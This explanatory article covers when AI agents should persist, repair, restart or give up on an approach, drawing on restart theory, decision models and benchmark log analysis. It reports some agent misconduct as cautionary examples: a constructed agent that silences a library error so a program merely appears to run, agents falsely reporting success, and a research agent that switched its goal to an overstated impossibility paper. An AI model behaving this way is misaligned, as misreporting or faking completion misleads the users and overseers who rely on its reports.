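# When escalating solution complexity should make an AI agent abandon its approach

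## What it means for an agent to abandon an approach

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps. At each step it calls a tool, such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser, reads the result and chooses the next action. Agents install software, fix bugs, fill in forms and search for information. The number of steps may range from two or three for a small task to hundreds for a large one.

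Early in a long task, an agent usually settles on an approach, which is its strategy for completing the task, as distinct from the task itself or any single step. Some approaches cannot work, but an agent using one may meet only small obstacles, each with a plausible fix, and use up all its resources on the fixes. Abandoning the approach means stopping the fixes and either doing the task another way or giving up the task altogether.

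### Agents, harnesses, runs and budgets

In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation, a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It opens the file and the tests, edits the file, and runs the tests again, and all three pass. It then writes a one-line report, which ends the loop because the message contains no tool call. The task took four turns, or passes through the loop.

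The model does only part of this work. The harness is the software that executes the model's commands, passes the results back, keeps the history and enforces limits. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) defines it by four parts: the loop, the tools, some management of what the model gets to read, and controls that work even if the model doesn't follow instructions. (An *evaluation* harness is different software, which sets tasks for an agent and grades the results.) A test of an agent therefore measures the model and harness working together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The model may decide to abandon an approach, or the harness may force it to.

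A run, also called a trajectory, is the full sequence of actions an agent takes and results it sees in one attempt at a task. The run includes the agent's closing message, which may be false. For example, an agent can report that it booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation.

Agent runs have budgets. For example, a developer using Anthropic's tools can cap the number of turns or the dollars spent, and the run ends when it reaches the cap, even if the work is incomplete. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes the budget in its definition of a task, along with the goal, the conditions that must hold throughout and the actions the agent is permitted to take. The budget belongs in that definition because every step an agent takes on one approach leaves fewer resources for the alternatives.

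### A sign-out button and an installation

OneDev's *When an Ordinary Workflow Needs a Hack, Ask AI to Step Back* describes a bug on the company's own website. After OneDev, which makes a software development platform, moved the site to a new web framework with a coding agent's help, signing out worked only some of the time. The agent deleted every possible form of the session cookie, created a special address for signing out, exempted that address from the site's general login handling, and changed how the page responded to clicks. Finally, it added a page that waited 250 milliseconds before sending the user to the home page, and signing out then worked reliably.

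The developer did not know the framework but objected: "This is a very common workflow. It should not require a timing hack." The agent was told to review the whole login process and found that two parts of the site were both managing the user's session. One could renew the session just as the other was deleting it, and the delay only changed which finished last. Removing the duplication made all the patches unnecessary.

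This is only one story, and it ended well; a developer who demanded a deeper cause and found none would have had less reason to write it up. But it shows the pattern clearly. No single patch was foolish, but needing so many for such a simple task was a sign that something was wrong.

In a constructed example of the same pattern, a user asks an agent to install and run a data-analysis program. The program's documentation lists Python 3.9 to 3.11 as supported, but the agent uses Python 3.12, which is already on the machine.

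The program needs a numerical library whose current release won't install on Python 3.12. The agent pins an exact older release, from before the library declared an upper limit on the Python version. That release has no prebuilt copy for 3.12, so the installer has to build it from source, and the build fails with the error that there is no module named "distutils". The agent patches the build file to load a substitute from another package. The library now builds, but it raises an error when the program loads it. The agent adds a few lines that catch and discard the error, and the program starts.

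A window has opened, but the task may not be done, because the agent has just silenced the only message relevant to whether the program's figures are correct. If the agent had installed Python 3.11 at the start, it would have needed none of the three fixes.

Python's developers removed distutils, an old module for building packages, in version 3.12, according to the Python documentation's *distutils* page. The Fedora Project, which maintains a Linux distribution, tells its packagers that adding setuptools, which includes a copy of the module, sometimes works around the removal, but that the copy is not fully compatible with the original.

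### How far back an agent can turn

"Turning back" covers several quite different moves.

| Level | What the agent does | In the installation example |
|---|---|---|
| Retry a step | Repeats the same action, perhaps after a wait | Runs the install command again in case the download failed |
| Repair the plan | Fixes the broken part and keeps the rest | Patches the build file |
| Backtrack | Returns to an earlier state and continues differently from there | Removes the old library release and looks for another library that runs on 3.12 |
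| Restart | Begins the task again, with or without notes or work from the earlier attempt | Deletes the installation and starts from the user's request |
| Replace the approach | Adopts a different strategy | Installs Python 3.11 and follows the documentation |
| Give up or hand over | Ends the task, or asks a person to decide | Reports the version conflict and asks whether it may install another Python |

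The options in the table differ both in how much work the agent throws away and in whether it changes its approach, so they don't form a single scale from mild to drastic. A restart throws away nearly all the work but may leave the approach unchanged. An agent that deletes the installation and starts again without notes will find Python 3.12 on the machine again, and may well use it again. Wang and colleagues make the general point that if the fault lies in the plan, an agent restored to a saved state will replay it. An agent can also replace its approach and keep most of its work, such as the program's source code and settings.

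These moves also have preconditions. Retrying is safe only if the earlier attempt did not take effect or if repeating it is harmless, as it is for a download but not for a payment. Backtracking needs a state to return to. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, saves a checkpoint at each user request, but according to Anthropic's glossary for the product, rewinding does not undo a shell command's changes to a file unless the agent had already changed that file with its editing tools. In the installation example, most of the changes came from shell commands, so rewinding could clear the earlier work from the agent's history but leave the old library on the machine.

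Designers disagree about the order in which an agent should try these moves. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) proposes that the agent must exhaust local retries before it patches, and exhaust patches before it may ask for a new plan, because a new plan is the most resource-intensive and least predictable remedy. Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, would have the harness diagnose the type of failure first and pick the remedy to match, so that a timeout leads to a retry and an invalid plan to replanning. They also warn that replanning from scratch can throw away useful partial work. In a third design, whose prompt is printed in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), the model judges whether the failed plan is salvageable and chooses between starting over and continuing from the last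 successful action.

The ladder suits an agent whose plan is basically sound. For the installation, it would require something close to the bad run described above. A patch fixed each failure, so the ladder would never have let the agent question the Python version. Diagnosis avoids that only if it is correct, and "no module named distutils" looks far more like a missing package than a wrong choice made several steps earlier.

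Giving up is also a legitimate way to abandon an approach. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that set up other people's code, notes that a correct setup may not always be possible. The best result is then an honest report of the obstacle. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* similarly describes agents that pause for a person's judgement when something blocks them. Some classification schemes don't separate giving up from getting stuck in a loop. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office-software tasks, has a single entry for both in its list of recovery strategies, although only the agent that gave up has stopped using its budget.

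### Effort, workaround depth and departure from a supported setup

In both stories, the warning was in the shape of the solution. Three features of that shape can serve as signals, but each also has an innocent explanation.

The most obvious sign is **effort beyond what was expected**, whether in turns, time, tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) or money. For example, an installation that should take five commands has taken forty. But the expectation is often a guess, because people use agents largely for tasks whose length nobody can predict. Wang and colleagues distinguish the length a task requires from the length a run reaches, and note that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. Someone watching the run can't tell from the count alone whether the task needed all eighty.

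Some tasks take long effort even with a good approach. *SetupX* (2026), a study of agents that prepare code repositories for use, contrasts lark, which has few dependencies and a simple installation, with acme, whose optional links to two large machine-learning libraries require closely matched versions. Long effort on lark would be a reason to suspect the approach, but on acme it would be expected whether the approach was good or bad.

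**Workaround depth** is the number of workarounds in a chain where each is needed because of the one before. A workaround is a step added only to get past an obstacle that the current approach created or ran into. The installation has a depth of three because the patch was needed only because of the pin, and the discarded error comes from a library that built only because of the patch. Three workarounds for three unrelated obstacles would have a depth of one.

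A run can therefore collect many workarounds without much depth. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work at the command line, describes a failed attempt to set up the monitoring program Prometheus in which the agent cycled through reinstalling the programming language, changing network and checksum settings, adding time limits and clearing locked files. The agent was repeating fixes more than building them on one another, and counting the fixes would not distinguish these two patterns.

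A long chain of fixes suggests a wrong plan because one early mistake can make all of them necessary, and correcting it removes the need for them. But old or neglected software sometimes does need one fix on top of another, with no cleaner alternative. A workaround can also be a good experiment. OneDev's account argues that its 250-millisecond delay was useful because it proved that timing mattered, which narrowed the search, and that the error would have been to leave the delay in place and call the job finished.

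**Departure from a supported setup** means leaving the combinations of tools, versions and settings that their makers document and maintain. It can appear earlier than the other two. In the installation example, it was present at the first command, before anything had failed, while effort was still low and depth was zero.

An agent that departs from the documented versions may be making the mistake that causes its run to fail, or it may be doing no harm, depending on why the version limit exists and whether it is still current. *Requires-Python upper limits*, a discussion among Python developers, gives the example of Numba, a package that speeds up numerical code. Numba relies on internal details of Python that change between versions, so its developers have to adapt it to each new one, and a user who ignores the limit can expect things to break. The same discussion mentions another package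 whose upper limit was artificial. Limits also go out of date. At the time of the discussion, a Numba release for the newest Python was about to appear.

Sometimes the supported route is unavailable, for example because the user's employer permits only Python 3.12 on its machines. The signals are the same as before, since the three steps have the same depth and depart as far from the documentation. But with fewer alternatives, the pin and the patch may be the best way forward. The discarded error is hard to defend in either case.

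### Persisting too long and stopping too soon

An agent that persists too long with a failing approach can use up its budget and may leave behind a damaged machine or a result that only looks finished. An agent can also drop an approach that would have succeeded within the budget. This premature abandonment is harder to see, because the run doesn't show that the approach would have worked. An agent that does this repeatedly may start several sound plans without completing any of them.

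An agent can persist too long or give up too early, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. In Anthropic's example of the failing tests, a cap of two turns would have prevented endless patching, but it would also have ended the run just before the edit that fixed the bug.

Researchers in the 1990s, who described software agents in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, were already asking when an agent should drop an intention. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) reviews their answers. An agent with "blind" commitment keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A "single-minded" agent also drops it when success looks impossible, and an "open-minded" one when the goal no longer matters. But an agent that reconsiders at every step gets little else done. Kinny and Georgeff compared "bold" agents, which never reconsidered, with "cautious" ones, which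 always did. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011) recounts that bold agents did better in settings that changed little and cautious agents did better in settings that changed fast.

People who work with coding agents face the same choice. The programmer Kent Beck, in *Augmented Coding & Design*, describes complexity building up in a project until the agent "spins for hours" without adding the next feature. Beck can then start over or repair the design by hand, and admits that abandoning promising work is frustrating. The frustration is reasonable if the work still improves the chances of finishing. Otherwise, it reflects what psychologists call the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because of what has already been invested in it. An agent might be subject to something similar.

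Unexpected effort, stacked workarounds and departures from the supported setup can all be evidence that an agent's plan is wrong. The questions are when this evidence should persuade the agent, and whether agents can learn to act on it without also giving up on tasks that are merely hard. No single signal is enough to decide, because the choice depends on whether the agent is more likely to succeed with its remaining budget by continuing or by starting over.

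## Deciding whether to continue, repair or start again

The basic rule is that an agent should restart when a fresh attempt is clearly more likely to work than carrying on.

### The restart rule

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, give the rule a precise form. Let B be the agent's whole budget, counted in steps, and t the number of steps it has used. The history h_t consists of the task, the agent's actions so far and the results it saw. The **prefix value**, V(h_t), is the agent's chance of success if it carries on from that point and uses the B − t steps it has left. The **restart value**, R(x, B − t), is the probability that a fresh run of the same task x succeeds within B − t steps. The agent should restart at the first step where

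R(x, B − t) − V(h_t) ≥ μ

Here μ is a margin, which Shen and colleagues set at 0.10. Both probabilities are estimates, so without a margin the agent would restart whenever noise made restarting look better.

The rule doesn't treat steps already spent as a loss the agent must recover. Two agents in the same state, with the same knowledge and 40 steps left, should make the same choice even if one took 10 steps to get there and the other took 60. Past steps matter only because they revealed something about the approach and used up some of the budget.

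A smaller budget lowers both values, but it often lowers the restart value more because a fresh attempt has to repeat the early work. Suppose a developer runs an agent eight times on a task with a budget of 100 steps. Five runs succeed, but only two of them finish within 40 steps. The restart value is then about 0.63 at the start and 0.25 once the agent has used 60 steps. An agent with a 30% chance of finishing should continue at that point, although it should have restarted if it had the same chance near the beginning.

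Predicting failure is therefore not enough to justify a restart. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) consider a monitor (a separate model or rule that watches a run) that predicts failure with 90% accuracy. They calculate that restarting whenever it predicts failure could do anything from lowering the success rate by 5 percentage points to raising it by 35, depending only on how often the restarts succeed.

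The following numbers produce that range. Out of 100 runs, 50 would fail, and the monitor stops 45 of them. It also stops 5 of the 50 that would have succeeded. If restarts never work, the net loss is 5 successes. If 80% of restarts work, the 50 restarts produce 40 successes, for a net gain of 35.

Jain and Vedam also show that the loss from a wrong choice equals the difference between the values of the two options. An agent that chooses wrongly when V and R are almost equal loses almost nothing, so choosing correctly matters most when they are far apart.

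### How a workaround becomes evidence

Researchers can measure V by resuming an agent many times from the same saved state, but an agent in the middle of a task has to estimate V from what it has seen. It can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, to calculate how much a workaround should change the estimate.

In the installation example, the agent has pinned an old release of the library and patched the build file. Suppose there is still a 0.8 chance at this point that the plan is sound, meaning that the program can work properly on Python 3.12. The library then raises an error when the program loads it, and the agent needs a third workaround. Suppose a sound plan would need a third workaround with probability 0.1, and an unsound plan with probability 0.6.

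Out of 100 such situations, 80 involve a sound plan, and 8 of those need a third workaround. The other 20 involve an unsound plan, and 12 of those need one. So among the 20 situations that need a third workaround, only 8 involve a sound plan:

P(sound | third workaround) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.4

A single workaround has halved the probability that the plan is sound. If the library had loaded without trouble, the same calculation would have raised that probability from 0.8 to 0.9.

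To calculate V, suppose the agent has a 0.7 chance of finishing if the plan is sound and a 0.05 chance if it isn't, because it might stumble on another route. V then falls from 0.57 before the third workaround to 0.31 after it. Suppose also that a fresh attempt using Python 3.11 has a 0.5 chance of succeeding within the remaining budget, and that the margin is 0.1.

| Situation | Chance the plan is sound | V | R | Better choice |
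|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the third workaround | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.50 | Continue |
| After the third workaround | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.50 | Restart |
| Same, but sound plans need a third workaround half the time | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Continue |
| Same as the second row, but a fresh attempt rarely works | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.20 | Continue |

The third row changes only the chance that a sound plan needs a third workaround, from 0.1 to 0.5, which might be realistic for an old program with awkward dependencies. The workaround is then no surprise, and continuing is the best option.

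The last row could describe a user whose employer forbids other versions of Python. The plan is probably wrong, but restarting would make things worse. Asking the user for an exception might be better than continuing or restarting.

The restart value of 0.5 also assumes that the fresh attempt uses Python 3.11. If an agent restarting without notes would choose 3.12 again three times out of four, the restart value would be only about 0.36, even if those repeats did as well as continuing. That is barely above the 0.31 for continuing, and not enough to justify throwing the work away.

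All these probabilities are invented, and a developer would have to estimate the real ones from past runs. The figures of 0.1 and 0.6 are for a third workaround *given the first two*. This condition matters because a single awkward library may cause a whole chain of workarounds, even if the plan is basically fine. An agent that treated each workaround as independent and equally strong evidence would become too pessimistic too quickly.

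### When a long wait predicts a longer one

Sometimes a harness can detect only that a run hasn't finished. Whether this is a bad sign depends on how finishing times are distributed. Computer scientists have studied this question for randomized search algorithms, which make some choices at random and so can take very different amounts of time on the same problem.

The decision depends mainly on the completion hazard, which is the chance of finishing at the next step given that the run hasn't already finished. If the hazard falls as the run goes on, the expected remaining time grows, and restarting helps. If it rises, the expected remaining time shrinks, and the agent should keep going. If it stays constant, a new run is as promising as the current one.

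People often resend an email that gets no reply, an everyday example of a restart that Lorenz (2017) gives in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*. With unlimited time, restarting shortens the expected total time if at some point the expected remaining wait exceeds the expected length of a fresh run. This happens when most runs are short and a few are enormously long, but never when a job is equally likely to take any time up to an hour, since after 50 minutes, for example, at most 10 remain.

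Lorenz also offers a quick test. Restarts help whenever the median run time is less than half the mean. Half of all runs finish by the median, so restarting at that point takes two attempts on average, and the expected total run time is at most twice the median. If the median is 10 steps and the mean is 50, restarting every 10 steps cuts the expected total to 20 or less.

Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000), in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, found this shape in many problems. They ran a solver 10,000 times on one school-timetabling problem, changing only the random choices. In 80% of the runs, the solver found a timetable within 1,000 backtracks, which are points where it undoes a choice and tries another. But 5% of the runs, or about a quarter of those that passed 1,000 backtracks, had still found nothing after 1,000,000.

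Their explanation is that in many problems, a few critical choices largely determine the rest. A solver that gets these right early finishes quickly, but one that gets any of them wrong may spend an enormous amount of time rearranging the unimportant choices, although no arrangement of them can work. Patching a library on the wrong version of Python, as happened in the installation, is a similar mistake on a smaller scale.

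Restarts can help greatly in such cases, but only with a suitable cutoff. On a problem about delivering packages by truck and aeroplane, restarting every 16 backtracks led to a solution after 1,861 backtracks on average, even though fewer than one run in a hundred succeeded. The average rose to 147,816 with a cutoff of 4, because the runs were too short, and to 307,550 with a cutoff of 128,000, because the solver spent so long on hopeless runs. Restarts help less on problems without a heavy tail. On a block-stacking puzzle, they only cut the time from 30 minutes to 23.

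A developer who knows the distribution of run times can calculate the best cutoff. If the distribution is unknown, the developer can use a universal schedule that Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman devised in 1993. Its run lengths go 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, in whatever unit the developer chooses, so most runs are short but some are longer. The expected total time is within a logarithmic factor of that of the best fixed cutoff.

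*Choosing restart strategy at partial knowledge of process statistics* (2023) points out that, even with that guarantee, the schedule may be worse than never restarting. Gomes and colleagues found that the schedule often took too long to reach useful run lengths, and noted that its analysis assumes unlimited time, which no agent has.

Some evidence from language models is encouraging, though. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) reports 20,000 simulations of the schedule, based on results from real runs of a language-model search. On average, the schedule trailed the best mix of run lengths, chosen with hindsight, by at most 1.3 reward points at budgets of up to 160 iterations. It overtook a policy of repeated 30-iteration runs after about 50 iterations.

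With a fixed budget, no cutoff is safe for every task. Jain and Vedam prove this with two simple cases. In the first, every run finishes one step after the cutoff, so an agent that restarts there never succeeds. In the second, a run either finishes by the cutoff or never finishes, so the agent should restart. With a 30% chance of success per attempt and a budget for four attempts, restarting raises the overall chance from 30% to 76%. If the only information available is that a run is unfinished, a harness can't distinguish the two cases. It also needs either experience with similar tasks or some sign of real progress.

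Experience with similar tasks can also mislead an agent into restarting. Suppose half its tasks are easy, with a 20% chance of finishing at each step, and half are hard, with a 2% chance. Across all tasks, the hazard (the chance of finishing at the next step) is 11% at first and about 2.3% after 20 unsuccessful steps, because nearly all the easy tasks are done by then. Restarting still gains nothing, because the chance on any one task never changes and the restart will face the same task. The falling hazard seems to favour restarting only if the agent compares its current run with an average fresh run on *any* task.

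In a related result, Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of agents' success against task length could come from a mixture of tasks, each with a constant failure rate. Some researchers had concluded from these curves that the failure rate falls during a task. Zhao shows that running each task several times can help to separate the two explanations. *Continue or Restart?* (2026), a study of coding agents, similarly uses repeated attempts to measure how much of a learned restart policy's advantage over random restarts comes from picking the right tasks and how much comes from picking the weaker attempts at a given task.

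Restart theory also assumes that each new attempt is an independent draw. The solvers used by Gomes and colleagues chose at random only between options tied for the best score, and ties were rare. To make attempts vary more, the researchers had the solvers treat all options with nearly the best score as tied. A language model with strong habits also varies too little between attempts.

### Repair, replan or abandon

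An agent with a broken plan can carry on unchanged, repair part of the plan, start again from nothing, or give up. In *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, Tewari (2026) works out when each option is best.

In Tewari's model, something breaks while an agent is carrying out a plan, for example because an airline cancels a flight or a tool stops accepting requests. The best choice depends mainly on the **effective depth** of the damage, d, which is the share of the remaining actions that are broken or depend on a broken one. (It is unrelated to workaround depth, which counts fixes stacked on one another.) The choice also depends on the **stability price**, σ, a penalty for each action that differs between the old plan and the new one.

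The table gives the payoffs at the paper's baseline settings, where the plan has 30 actions left and the best available outcome is worth 40 units.

| Option | What reduces its payoff | Baseline payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | The work of repairing, the lower quality of a patched plan, and a few changed actions | 40 − 6d^1.2 − 8d^1.5 − 7.5σd |
| Replan | The work of making a new plan, and many changed actions | 40 − 3 − 24σ |
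| Abandon | Nothing, but the agent gets only the value of the alternative, such as handing the task to a person | 30 |

The payoff of repair falls as the damage gets deeper, while the payoff of a new plan stays the same, so replanning becomes better than repair above a threshold depth. When changes carry no penalty (σ = 0), the threshold is a depth of about 0.32, where 6d^1.2 + 8d^1.5 equals 3. At a stability penalty of 0.25, the deductions for a new plan total 9 units and the threshold rises to about 0.65. Once the penalty reaches about 0.67, repair is better than replanning at every depth.

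Suppose the damage affects half the remaining plan. With no stability penalty, repairing is worth 34.6 units and replanning 37, so the agent should make a new plan. With a penalty of 0.25, repairing is worth 33.6 and replanning only 31, so the agent should repair the existing plan. The choice switches at a penalty of about 0.12.

Abandoning can also replace replanning. With these numbers, once the price exceeds about 0.29, a new plan is worth less than the 30 units for handing over. The agent should then repair light damage, hand over after heavy damage, and never replan.

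The stability price represents the disruption that a change of plan causes others, such as a person who approved the plan or other agents relying on it. That disruption is still to come, so an agent that keeps a worse plan to avoid it isn't committing the sunk-cost fallacy. The stability price matters more as planning takes less effort. If making a new plan takes almost no effort and changing plans carries no penalty, the threshold falls towards zero, and the agent should replan at almost every disturbance. Tewari therefore recommends that developers explicitly penalise agents for changing plans, so that agents don't keep discarding plans other people depend on.

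#### Why early mistakes are so expensive

The same broken action can do very different amounts of damage, depending on how much of the plan rests on it. Tewari gives a formula for the average. If one action breaks at random in a plan of n actions, the expected number that the agent has to recheck is

1 + R(G)/n

Here R(G) is the number of pairs of actions in which one depends on the other, directly or through other actions. It is unrelated to the restart value R.

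A plan might have four actions in a row: choose a version of Python, install the library, start the program and produce the figures. It has six dependent pairs, so a fault in one action affects 1 + 6/4 = 2.5 actions on average. Counting directly gives the same answer, because a fault in the first action affects all four, a fault in the second affects three, and so on. If the four actions were independent, the average would be 1.

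The effect grows with the size of the plan. In a single chain of 30 actions, a random fault affects 15.5 of them on average, or 52% of the plan. In three separate chains of 10, it affects 5.5, or 18%. With free changes and a threshold of 32%, the typical fault calls for a new plan in the long chain and a repair in the short ones.

The wrong version of Python is at the start of the agent's chain of actions, so almost everything the agent has done since is suspect. But the formula counts every dependent action as damaged, which may be too pessimistic. If the agent can find a substitute that does the same job as the broken part, the later actions may still be valid.

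#### When diagnosis is worth the cost

In the installation, unlike in the earlier cases, the agent doesn't know how deep the damage is. The message about a missing module could mean that one package is absent, which is a shallow problem, or that the Python version is wrong, which is a deep one.

Suppose shallow and deep faults are equally likely, with depths of 0.1 and 1, and that changes are free. At the baseline settings, repairing a shallow fault is worth about 39.4 units, repairing a deep one is worth 26, and replanning is worth 37 either way. An agent that can't tell which fault it has should replan and get 37. If it diagnoses the fault first, it can repair a shallow one and replan for a deep one, for an average of about 38.2. Diagnosis is therefore worthwhile if it uses less than about 1.2 units.

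If the possible depths were 0.5 and 1 instead, the agent would replan in both cases, so a diagnosis would have no value. Diagnosis is useful only when its possible results would lead to different choices. Always replanning is therefore the right policy when the damage is reliably deep and a new plan is worth having.

### Patch debt

Deciding what to do is easier after a single break than in a long run where the agent has already made several repairs. Tewari extends the model to repeated breaks by adding **patch debt**, the number of repairs since the agent last made a fresh plan. Each repair adds a small ongoing burden, for example because later steps have to accommodate it, and this burden lasts until the agent makes a new plan.

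A simplified example, which ignores further breaks, shows how this leads to a rebuild. Suppose the agent has just hit a new obstacle. A repair takes 1 unit of work and a new plan takes 6. Each repair still in place adds 0.1 units per step, so with 20 steps left, each will add 2 more units by the end.

- With no earlier repairs in place, patching costs 1 + 2 = 3 units, and the agent should patch.
- With one earlier repair in place, patching leaves two of them and costs 1 + 4 = 5, which is still less than 6.
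- With two in place, patching costs 1 + 6 = 7, and the agent should rebuild.

Rebuilding is the better choice here because it also removes the extra work caused by the earlier repairs, even though no single repair takes more work than the ones before it. Near the end of the task, the same agent should keep patching. With only 5 steps left, the third patch would take 2.5 units of work in total, which makes it a better choice than rebuilding.

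There is no fixed number of patches after which an agent should start again. Tewari proves that repair becomes steadily less attractive relative to replanning as debt accumulates, and that the agent must eventually rebuild if the running cost of the debt can grow beyond the extra cost of a new plan. If the cost of debt levels off before that, patching forever can be optimal.

The model also implies that when every revision uses resources, the best policy is to leave some mismatch between the plan and the world uncorrected. An agent following this policy will sometimes carry out a plan that it wouldn't choose if it were starting afresh. This might look like the sunk-cost effect, so persistence alone doesn't show that an agent is irrational.

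The assumption that every repair adds debt is doubtful, as Tewari acknowledges. In OneDev's sign-out bug, the repair that removed the duplicate session handling made all the earlier patches unnecessary, but it would have counted as one more patch in a tally of repairs.

### Testing the theory

Tewari tested the results only against the model itself. A separate program evaluated the payoffs about 1.6 million times and found no violation of the predicted thresholds. It also confirmed the dependency formula on 600 random plans and solved the repeated-break model for 59 sets of parameters, all of which produced a threshold. These checks are good evidence that the algebra is right, but they don't show that the costs of real repairs and new plans have the shape the model assumes. Tewari ran no experiments with agents.

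The figures of 0.32 and 0.65 shouldn't go into anyone's harness, because they follow from inputs that Tewari chose for illustration. A developer could measure some of the real inputs, such as the tokens a repair uses, from ordinary logs. The loss of quality from repairing is harder to measure, because the developer would have to both repair and replan after the same break and compare the results.

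The closest experimental comparison comes from travel planning. In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three systems an accepted itinerary and told them that a flight, hotel or attraction was no longer available. One system made a completely new plan, using a language model to extract the traveller's requirements and a constraint solver to satisfy them. Another repaired the affected part of the plan without a language model, widening the repair if necessary. The third used a language model to edit the itinerary directly.

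When one part of a travel plan was unavailable, replanning with the best of three language models succeeded in 485 of 500 cases, and repair succeeded in 484. But successful new plans changed about 6.6 items on average, while successful repairs changed 1. A traveller who had already told friends about the trip would have good reason to prefer the repair.

When two or three things were unavailable at once, repair succeeded in 178 of 200 cases and editing in 134 to 151, depending on the model. Replanning succeeded in 186 cases with the best model, but in 171 and 168 with the other two, fewer than repair. No strategy was best on every measure.

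Tewari argues that this pattern fits the theory, since several simultaneous problems mean deeper damage and a better planner makes replanning more attractive. It fits only loosely, because Tewari placed the benchmark's results on the model's chart by judgement and fitted no parameters to them. Yuan and colleagues didn't match the groups of cases for difficulty, so something other than the number of problems may have changed the results. The repair system also ran out of time in 12 of the 200 cases, more than the 8 cases by which it lost.

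Tewari's assumption that repairing slight damage costs almost nothing fits the benchmark less well. The language model that edited itineraries used around 20,000 tokens per case to change about one item, while the replanning system used around 1,000 to produce a whole new itinerary. A solver did most of the replanning, so this is weak evidence about agents in general, but it shows that a small change to a plan can take many tokens.

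Unlike the agent in the installation, the systems in the benchmark also started with a plan that had once worked and knew exactly which part of it had failed. An agent whose plan was wrong from the beginning has to work that out from the obstacles it meets before it can compare the payoffs.

In 125 of the benchmark's 500 single-problem cases, the right answer was to give up, because a hotel that the traveller required was unavailable and no valid itinerary existed. With the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash, the replanning system recognised only 85 of these cases, while the editing system recognised all 125. Replanning fixed more of the solvable cases, by 338 to 318, but editing did better overall because it recognised more of the impossible ones.

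## Persisting too long and stopping too soon in benchmark runs

Most benchmarks report only whether an agent completed each task. An agent that patches a hopeless plan for ninety steps and one that drops a good plan after five both score zero, although their developers would need opposite fixes. Somebody has to read the runs to tell these failures apart.

### Reading a failed run

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that evaluators should routinely analyze agents' logs. They divide a complete log into three parts. The inputs are everything the agent had before it acted, including the task, its constraints, the tools and the stopping conditions. The execution is the run, including the model's reasoning where the developer can get it. The outputs are the final submission, the grader's decision and the rubric behind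 it. Anyone studying persistence also needs the budget left at each step, because stopping with 5% left is very different from stopping with 60%.

Separating a retry from a change of approach is harder, because different commands can belong to the same approach. In the installation example, the agent's three fixes were quite different, but all kept Python 3.12. A reader of the log can identify the choice that later steps depend on, here the Python version, and check whether the agent ever revisited it. Conversely, an agent that runs the same install command under Python 3.12 and then under 3.11 has changed its approach.

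Columbia University DAPLab's *Coherence Collapse*, a diagnostic framework for coding agents, separates runs that never reach the relevant code from runs that reach it and then lose coherence. An agent that found the right file but muddled its edits may need to discard the edits but keep working in that file.

The evaluator also has to record how each run ended, and most endings are ambiguous.

| How the run ended | What to check before calling it an error |
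|---|---|
| The agent reported success | Whether the result works, and whether the agent hid an error to get there |
| The agent reported an obstacle and stopped | Whether any route to success existed within the remaining budget |
| The agent stopped without an answer or explanation | Whether it refused the task, or the harness crashed |
| The harness ended the run at a cap | Whether the agent was still making progress |
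| The agent delivered something other than what the task required | When it changed the goal, and how much budget it had left |

An agent that reports an obstacle may be right, because benchmarks contain faulty tasks. Kirgis and colleagues checked τ-Bench Airline, which simulates customer service for an airline, and found problems in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine of them, the official answer conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow. Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

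### Two research projects that never restarted

Many of the same researchers, led from Princeton University, also studied some very long runs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading AI conference. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

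One paper, on "personas", was about whether developers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. The other was about building a detector for TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. The detector would raise an alarm when such a model becomes less accurate on new data, before the correct answers are known.

Each agent had a virtual machine, web access, $3,000 in model credits and additional credits for graphics processors. It had six days, a 120-hour deadline plus a 24-hour extension. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness.

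The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the harness, which the researchers fixed. Before the study, nine of eleven colleagues who answered a survey question had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

Both papers still failed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 ("reject") and the TabPFN paper a 1 ("strong reject").

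Within 14 hours, the TabPFN agent had ruled out all six approaches it considered. It had roughly 110 hours left before the original deadline, but it never changed its approach to the problem again. It switched its goal to writing a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, and took that paper through ten rounds of AI review and revision. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded it, called the step from a few failed signals to a general impossibility "a huge leap". The agent finished with 59% of its model credits unspent.

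The personas agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring and to compare three methods, but it settled on the first after five hours, when a quick test gave some positive results. Later, a fairer comparison with a rival method overturned the paper's main claim. During the extension, the agent ran a nine-hour test of another method, but that failed too. It used just over a third of its model credits.

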